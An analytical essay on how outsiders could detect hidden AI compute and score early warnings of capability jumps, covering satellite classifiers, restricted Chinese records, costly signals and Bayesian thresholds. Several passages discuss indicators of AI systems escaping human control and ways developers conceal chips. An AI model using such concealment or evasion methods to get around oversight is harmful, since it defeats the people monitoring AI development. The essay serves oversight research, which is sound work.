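Hidden chips still need a building, power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could find facilities that violate an international agreement on AI. It relies on a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every site in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

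The likely reason is cooling. At 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s by their estimate, a data center fits into roughly 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so such a small building with so much cooling equipment looks odd. At 1 megawatt, the building can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, the equipment fits inside a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

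Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Researchers estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Many other customers use large amounts of power around the clock, including 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. They suggest thermal images, because chips that run constantly may keep a building within a narrow temperature range all day.

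The 10-megawatt threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from one small, open study, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The study also didn't test the classifier against owners who were trying to evade detection. A real search would also have to reject ordinary buildings. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of 100,000 ordinary buildings, someone would have to check 1,000 false leads, however well it recognized data centers.

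Better chips also allow more computing under the same power limit. A 10-megawatt site has about 75 percent more computing capacity with GB200s than with H100s, and later chips will probably increase that capacity further without making the building easier to see.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents whose owners actively conceal them, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. This is a judgment about what could escape notice, and they acknowledge that they studied active concealment only briefly. They also suggest a rough upper limit of about a million H100-equivalents, which is how many they think would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to an owner, and they think much of the rest could be traced too.

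The Megaspeed case shows a weakness in that limit, because a chip can be missing even when its owner is known. In 90 days, a hidden site at the upper end of the range could deliver more than four times the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Its developer would still need the methods and the computing capacity for experiments that made those models possible.

Other evidence weakens less as sites get smaller. Baker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblower programs and the tracking of chips from owner to owner could work even if a developer spread its work over fairly small clusters. They also recommend examining suppliers' records, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. Most of these methods require legal powers or inside sources, so they would help a government more than an independent analyst.

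### When records disappear

Analysts can also lose access to records by publishing research based on them. CSET's June 2022 brief "Silicon Twist" used thousands of Chinese military purchasing records to show how the PLA obtained American-designed chips. BNN Bloomberg, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says this brief in particular drew Beijing's attention before China restricted foreign access to several databases.

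The restrictions also affected company databases, not just military records. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reports that the company database Qichacha began asking for a Chinese phone number that April. A competing database, Tianyancha, opened only for users in mainland China. Researchers had used such databases to find out who owned the suppliers named in tenders. The restrictions also made earlier reports harder to check, because readers could no longer look up the entries behind them.

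Foreign research could plausibly have caused some of this, but the evidence is mixed. In September 2022, China had begun enforcing new data export rules that covered far more than the material think tanks used. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, cites concerns in Chinese policy documents that foreigners could combine harmless pieces of public information into something sensitive. He calls the link between those concerns and the blocking of government websites circumstantial.

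Brussee's test shows how easily an outsider could mistake a poor connection for deliberate blocking. In November 2025 he tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 places. In Shanghai 91.3 percent of the sites worked, compared with 46.7 percent in the Netherlands. Only about 10 percent of the sites were deliberately blocking foreign visitors, and most of the other failures seemed to come from slow or badly connected networks.

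Blocked access to government websites affects a count of tenders in much the same way whatever the cause. An analyst in the Netherlands could reach only about half as many of these sites as one in Shanghai, and might therefore find about half as many notices. If access had worsened during the year, purchases would have appeared to fall. Units of the Inner Mongolian and Xinjiang governments are among those blocking foreign visitors. Huawei's Horinger campus is in Inner Mongolia, and a local government notice was the best evidence that its fourth building was finished.

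Researchers who kept copies of old records can still use them, but other people have to trust those researchers. Probasco and colleagues left out citations to individual PLA requests because the originals were offline and sensitive. In February 2025, China issued rules on sharing information about its military online, according to War on the Rocks. Some of the trade has moved to companies that sell Chinese data, as Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) describes. Outsiders can't easily repeat a search of a private dataset, even if the data is excellent.

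Buyers can also leave the records online and make them less informative. WireScreen found that some Chinese military units ordered servers from approved domestic brands with Nvidia chips inside, so the purchases looked domestic. Its dataset contains 177 records that name the A100 but only 58 that name the newer H100. The PLA may have bought fewer H100s, or it may have become more careful about naming them.

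Foreign estimates may rise when analysts lose access to data. In a 2023 essay in TIME, CSET researchers argued that analysts with less data may exaggerate China's abilities, and that policymakers may then assume the worst. Soviet secrecy had a similar effect in the 1950s, when American analysts replaced missing production figures with their own assumptions.

### Signals that are expensive to fake

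A signal is strong evidence of a project if it would be expensive to fake. A press release costs almost nothing, and a company can apply for permits in several counties while intending to build in only one. Installed equipment is stronger evidence because it costs so much that no company would buy it just to impress analysts. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Meta's Prometheus site had cost $18 billion for 691 megawatts, or about $26 million per megawatt.

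An example with invented numbers shows why installed cooling can be much stronger evidence than a press release. Suppose 90 percent of real projects put out a press release, as do 60 percent of projects that will never open. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a press release raises the chance that a project is real from 50 to 60 percent. Suppose also that 80 percent of real projects have their cooling installed by a certain date, compared with 4 percent of the others. The ratio is then 20, so seeing the cooling raises the chance from 50 to 95 percent.

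Even installed cooling doesn't prove that a site is running. SynMax examined a 50-megawatt building in Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported startup date of October 2025. Drone photographs from March 2026 show all the cooling equipment on the roof, but the company's thermal review found that the building was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it benefits from such examples, but the case still counts against any method that assumes a finished site opens on time.

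Power use is stronger evidence that equipment is running, though not that it is doing useful work. At $60 per megawatt-hour, using 100 megawatts for a year costs about $53 million. That is expensive for a bluff, but only about 2 percent of the $2.6 billion a 100-megawatt site would cost at Prometheus's rate. A government that badly wanted to look strong could afford it. Most companies could impress investors far more cheaply with a press release.

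Expensive signals are also better at confirming capacity than at ruling it out. A developer that wants to look smaller than it is can rent chips or split its equipment among several sites, though developers may also do either for ordinary commercial reasons.

### When several sources are really one

Analysts guard against deception mainly by comparing sources, which works only if the sources don't all depend on the same information. If three newspapers repeat the press release from the example above, an analyst who treats them as independent would raise the estimated chance that the project is real from 60 to 77 percent despite learning nothing new.

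Photographs taken by different people can all repeat the same error if they show the same staged event. David (2018), in *Communist Parades as an Intelligence Target*, describes how American attachés in Moscow processed film from their British, Canadian and French colleagues as well as their own. The pictures were valuable for measuring new weapons. But if the Soviet air force flew the same bombers past twice, photographs from all four countries would support the same wrong count.

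Estimates of chip smuggling have a similar problem. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, made an early estimate for 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on it to estimate that a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about the number and size of sellers largely from CNAS. The three estimates are broadly consistent, but a mistake by CNAS could have affected all of them.

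Epoch AI's two approaches also overlap. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that sellers in China had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in about three months. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of those chips may have been in the servers that appear in the Supermicro indictment. It combined the approaches by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the range because a high draw from one can offset a low draw from the other. Errors offset each other this way only if they are independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published range.

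Sources are more likely to be independent when different people created them for different reasons. For example, a regulator issues an air permit, a utility plans its substations to serve real demand, and a satellite photographs whatever is there. To fake all three, a company would have to deceive the regulator and the utility and put up convincing equipment. In 1957, the CIA similarly judged deception by a government least feasible when it required false data on a large scale and would involve or mislead many of that government's own officials.

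The risk from deception is greatest when there is no time to check a report. The CIA expected deception to work best in a crisis, when a single unconfirmed report might change a decision. A rumor that a competitor is about to finish a powerful model could similarly sway a developer deciding whether to delay its own.

### Suspicion without evidence

Analysts who know that concealment is possible can become too quick to suspect it. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, bedwards suggests that a military complex of about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing could hide a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). The site has signs of underground construction, and its military role would justify heavy security.

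All of this would be equally true of a military headquarters with no AI data center, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. The argument shows that the complex has enough room for one, but so do many other military bases. Team B reasoned similarly about Soviet submarine detection, treating a lack of evidence as a reason for more concern.

Real purchases can also raise this kind of suspicion. Before the 2003 invasion, US officials cited Iraq's reported acquisition of 100,000 high-strength aluminum tubes as evidence that it was building centrifuges to enrich uranium. Unlike the pure calcium from Bitterfeld, the tubes had a plausible non-nuclear use, in ordinary artillery rockets, which turned out to be the better explanation.

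An analyst can test a claim about a secret data center once it includes a size. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 145 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, so the analyst could look for power lines, a substation or a way to get rid of the heat. The developer would also need a source for the chips. If a careful search found none of these, the analyst should lower the probability that the site exists, though by less than if the developer weren't trying to hide it.

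## Setting a warning threshold and scoring it

An analyst can excuse almost any failed forecast by saying that the purchases were staged, if no capability jump follows a warning, or that the developer hid its chips, if a jump comes without one. To be accountable, the analyst has to write down the whole warning before anyone knows the outcome.

### What to write down

Analysts who warn of military attacks have worked on this problem for decades. In the early 1970s, Grabo, a US intelligence analyst, wrote a classified textbook that was later published as *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). It distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a step that analysts expect an adversary to take before an attack, such as calling up reservists. An indication is evidence that the adversary has taken it. Choosing the indicators in advance keeps an analyst from searching through hundreds of records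 afterward for the few that seemed to predict the event.

A written warning about AI might look like this, with invented probabilities:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Any developer releases a model at least 3.5 ECI points above the trend |
| Trend | Fitted to the scores of December 31, 2026, using the index's method on that date |
| Period | January 1 to June 30, 2027 |
| Indicator | From July to September 2026, one of five named developers added at least twice as much capacity as its usual growth implied |
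| Starting probability | 15 percent |
| Thresholds | 20 percent for extra testing, 60 percent for emergency restrictions |

Grabo recommends filing evidence by the date an event happened rather than the date the report arrived. An analyst testing AI forecasts on past cases needs both dates.

The warning should also give its probability as a number. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote US national intelligence estimates, found that even close colleagues understood words such as "possible" and "unlikely" very differently. On one scale that Grabo reproduces, "improbable" covers 10 to 40 percent. A warning that used only that word would hide a rise from 15 to 22 percent, which could change what a government should do.

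Warning levels can also be vague about what will happen next. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for the danger that people will lose the ability to stop or correct an AI system. The world is at level 2 if there are isolated incidents in deployed systems, and at level 4 if incidents are widespread. The scale can help engineers and officials agree on what has happened, but an official who hears "level 2" doesn't learn how likely level 4 is in the next six months.

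### What one surge in purchases is worth

Grabo thinks indicator lists are most useful to the people who compile them, because compiling a list makes them work out what an adversary would need to do. She cautions that ticking off the items has never produced a warning. An analyst also needs to know how often each item appears when no event follows.

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose that a jump comes in 15 percent of half-years. A surge in purchases appears before 80 percent of jumps, but also in 50 percent of the half-years without one. Over 200 half-years, that gives:

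| | Jump | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 24 | 85 | 109 |
| No surge | 6 | 85 | 91 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

A jump follows 24 of the 109 surges, or 22 percent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6, and multiplying it by the starting odds of 15 to 85 gives odds of 0.28 to 1, or a probability of 22 percent. Without a surge, the probability falls to 6 in 91, or about 7 percent.

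An analyst who warned at every surge would catch 80 percent of jumps, but 85 of the 109 warnings would be false alarms.

Deception can easily destroy a signal this weak. Suppose concealment cuts the rate of surges with a jump from 80 percent to 60, and staging raises the rate without a jump from 50 percent to 60. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a surge leaves the probability of a jump at 15 percent. An analyst who didn't know the rates had changed would still raise it to 22 percent. Grabo doubts that probability methods protect against deception and suspects they could make analysts more vulnerable to it, because seeing through a deception may require rejecting a large body of evidence that seems reliable.

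The real base rate is also very uncertain. In the four half-years of 2025 and 2026, only Claude Fable 5.2 probably met the working definition of a jump, which suggests a base rate of 25 percent. At that rate, the same surge would raise the probability of a jump to 35 percent. The base rate would have been 50 percent with one more jump and zero with one fewer.

Grabo describes two attempts to apply Bayes' theorem to past crises. One used the evidence available before the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in mid-October 1962. It put the chance that the Soviet Union was bringing in strategic missiles at less than 25 percent in mid-September and about 50 percent by the end of the first week of October. The other put the chance that China would intervene in the Korean War on a large scale at 75 percent as of mid-November 1950. Grabo believes the analysts who had studied the evidence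 most thoroughly might have said 83 percent without the theorem.

These results are less impressive than they look. Grabo notes that such studies can omit the irrelevant and misleading reports analysts faced at the time. An analyst who dislikes an answer can also adjust the likelihood ratios until the answer feels right. Recording the ratios with the forecast makes this harder.

### Three records of one site

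Records that all follow from one company's decision to build one site are not separate signals, so it is wrong to multiply their ratios. For example, if an analyst finds an air permit for a large new data center, then a news story about it, and then a satellite image of the building, treating each as a separate signal with a ratio of 1.6 gives a combined ratio of 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6, or about 4.1. That would wrongly raise the probability of a jump from 15 to 42 percent.

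The second and third records only make the analyst more certain that the surge is real. Suppose the permit alone makes the analyst 70 percent sure of that, and the image raises this to 95 percent. The probability of a jump, a weighted average of 22 percent (if the surge is real) and 7 percent (if it isn't), then rises from about 17 to 21 percent. More records of the same surge can't raise it above 22 percent.

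A news story may add even less. Grabo writes that press coverage of foreign affairs largely reflects what the government already knows, so it often isn't independent confirmation. Similarly, a story about a data center adds no evidence if the reporter learned of it from the permit. But Grabo also says the press sometimes has its own sources. Reuters' report on OpenAI's Strawberry project described a new method, which no permit would have shown.

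An analyst can group records by the decision behind them and give each group one likelihood ratio. Two sites may belong in the same group if one developer planned them together. Chip orders by two competitors may also be related, because both companies could be responding to the same new chip.

### Evidence closer to the event

Evidence from later in the chain is usually stronger than evidence from purchases, but it leaves less time to act. The next table continues the example, again with invented percentages. Each row is for an analyst who has already taken the rows above it into account.

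| Evidence | Seen before a jump | Seen without a jump | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a jump afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in purchases | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 22% |
| Unusual hiring | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 30% |
| Heavy internal use of a new model | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| Early tests well above the trend | 60% | 10% | 6 | 84% |

Without the surge in purchases, the final probability would be 76 percent instead of 84. The purchases add little once test results are available, but they may be the only evidence an outsider has six months earlier.

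Hiring is easy to observe when companies advertise jobs, but a fast-growing developer may hire testers or security staff without expecting a much stronger model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that governments could use financial intelligence to detect hiring and chip rentals, and could also interview researchers and people close to them. These methods would be especially useful for finding secret research, which needs relatively few chips.

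Prices are less helpful. A high price for using a model can suggest that the model is large, but developers usually publish that price when they release the model. Chip rental prices change earlier, but they reflect demand from the whole market.

Internal use is much closer to the event, but outsiders may learn of it only afterward, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that developers are unlikely to be surprised as AI takes over more of their research, so they should monitor this shift and tighten security as it happens. The paper also considers AI agents that could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. Purchasing records would give almost no warning of such agents, and the developer's own monitoring would matter most.

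Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) rate twelve kinds of evidence that an AI system is operating outside human control in *Signals in the Noise*. They consider procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings highly feasible to use but only moderately valuable for detection. Many of the most revealing traces, such as a company's internal logs, are not public. The ratings draw on 14 expert interviews and concern loss of control rather than capability jumps, so they offer only a rough comparison.

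Confidential reporting could give governments some of this private evidence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system modeled on how security researchers report software flaws. Someone who finds a dangerous capability would tell the developer and a legally protected coordinator, who would pass serious reports to the right government agency. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for developers to share information with governments, particularly about progress in automating AI research. Otherwise, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

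These proposals would help an official much more than an independent analyst, who would still work mostly from purchases and published results. A reporting system also depends on people being willing to report. If only the most careful developers reported, an official might wrongly find the others' silence reassuring.

### Choosing the threshold by its costs

How high the probability must be before someone acts depends on the response. If F is the cost of acting when no jump comes, and M is the net cost of failing to act when one does, acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds:

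Threshold = F ÷ (F + M)

M counts only the harm the response would have prevented, minus what the response would have cost. The table compares two responses, with invented costs.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Net cost of a miss (M) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | $5 million | $20 million | 20% |
| Emergency restrictions on training | $3 billion | $2 billion | 60% |

A surge in purchases is enough to justify extra testing, because it raises the probability from 15 to 22 percent. It isn't nearly enough to justify emergency restrictions, which in this example would require early test results. Testing would also help a government decide whether the restrictions are necessary.

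The benefit of acting on purchases is small even here. Over the 200 half-years, extra testing after every surge would save $480 million (24 jumps × $20 million) and waste $425 million (85 false alarms × $5 million), a net gain of $55 million. With the concealment and staging described earlier, surges would come before only 18 jumps and occur in 102 half-years with no jump, turning the gain into a loss of $150 million.

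A surge affects the decision only if the threshold lies between 7 and 22 percent. If a response is worthwhile at 5 percent, the government should maintain it whether or not it sees a surge. If the threshold is 60 percent, a surge alone can't justify the response.

Some people would object that $2 billion is far too low for the harm from a dangerous AI model. The Institute for Security and Technology says that even a 5 percent chance of the worst loss-of-control scenario should make it a priority. Grabo argues that the possible consequences can matter more to a policymaker than the odds. If emergency restrictions would prevent a net $50 billion of harm, the threshold for imposing them falls to just under 6 percent. But that is lower than the 7 percent chance that remains when there is no surge, so the same reasoning would justify keeping the restrictions in place permanently, with little need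 for purchasing records.

A capability jump also need not lead to disaster, and restrictions may fail to prevent the harm or only delay it. Anyone proposing restrictions should estimate how much harm they would prevent, and whether testing first would prevent most of it at a much lower cost.

Regulators already make a similar distinction between responses that take little effort and those that take a lot. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using training compute as a first filter that triggers notification and testing. They argue against using it alone to choose a model's safety measures, because a low threshold catches too many harmless models and a high one misses dangerous ones. A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below it.

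Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pretraining compute, since later training usually took about 1 percent as much. That advice is outdated now that reinforcement learning produces so much of the improvement. Because training methods change, any filter based on purchases also needs regular review.

### Planning before the evidence is clear

Policymakers who wait for a certain warning may not get one. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting in which US military planners tried to define an "unambiguous" sign of an approaching conflict and couldn't agree after more than 90 minutes. The article uses the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that planners shouldn't count on getting such a sign.

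But some actions require strong evidence. Grabo thinks that even if US intelligence had correctly predicted in September 1962 that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy couldn't have confronted the Soviets without convincing proof. In general, she finds that officials are most willing to act on weak evidence when they can take a small first step, such as a diplomatic approach.

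Governments can prepare for both situations by deciding in advance who will do what. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) discusses if-then rules, in which a dangerous capability triggers a specified response, so no one has to predict when it will appear. Mitre's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) urged the US government to plan for contingencies such as technological surprise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists policy options from a meeting of about 80 experts and officials. They include signposts, such as AI's ability to automate research or work on its own for long periods, and "no-regrets" preparations that would be useful on any timeline.

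The people affected by false alarms and missed events should set the thresholds, because analysts have incentives of their own. According to Grabo, a false alarm usually damages an intelligence analyst's reputation more than a missed event, so analysts tend to phrase warnings too cautiously. After a major surprise, they can become too easily alarmed. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, some of the most surprised officials began to expect an invasion of Romania, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on the Romanian border.

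Combining opinions can also hide a warning. If three analysts put the probability at 70, 40 and 15 percent, their average is 42, well below the threshold for emergency restrictions. Grabo found that a minority often made the most accurate judgments in a crisis. The policymaker should therefore see all three numbers and the reasons for them, even though the analyst at 70 percent may be wrong.

### The Brier score

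The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts that give probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose there are five half-years, with surges in the first, second and fourth and a jump only in the first.

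| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses purchases | 22%, 22%, 7%, 22%, 7% | 0.14 |
| Always gives the base rate | 15% each time | 0.16 |
| Never expects a jump | 0% each time | 0.20 |
| Always expects a jump | 90% each time | 0.65 |

The forecaster who always expects a jump never misses one, but has by far the worst score because of four confident false alarms. The forecaster who uses purchases does best, but only slightly and partly by luck. If the jump had come in the third half-year, when there was no surge, that forecaster would have scored 0.20 and done worse than the base rate.

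With the rates in the example, using purchases would improve the long-run score only from about 0.128 to 0.122. An advantage that small would take around 300 half-years, or 150 years, to stand out clearly from chance, so analysts also need to score claims they can check more often. Every quarter, an analyst could predict how much capacity each large site will have and when a new building will open. Scoring these predictions would quickly show whether the capacity estimates are accurate, although it wouldn't test the inference from capacity to capability.

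### Recording failures and reviewing them

A useful record covers every period, including those without a warning, so that it counts jumps that came unannounced. It also counts each renewed warning as a new forecast, because someone who predicts a jump every six months will eventually be right.

Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes range from full success to complete failure. For example, an analyst may predict a jump correctly but name the wrong developer, or warn too late for anyone to act. A developer might also respond to a warning by delaying its model, so that no jump comes in the stated period. Grabo notes that a successful warning can look like a false alarm in this way. The analyst should still count it as a false alarm under the original rule and add an explanation, since otherwise any false alarm could be reclassified as a success.

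Reviews after a surprise often find that the relevant information was available but nobody considered it. Grabo complains that these reviews keep rediscovering the same mistakes and making the same recommendations. A review is more useful if the analyst has written down beforehand what would change the estimate. For example, an analyst who puts the probability of a jump at 22 percent might write that a credible report of strong early test results would raise it above 60 percent, and that evidence that the new chips were serving customers would lower it to 15 percent.

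Six months later, a reviewer can check whether either kind of evidence appeared and whether the analyst responded as promised. If the chips were serving customers but the estimate stayed at 22 percent, the analyst made a mistake even if a jump followed. If the analyst couldn't name any evidence that would have lowered the estimate, the estimate had the same flaw as Team B's view of Soviet submarine detection.
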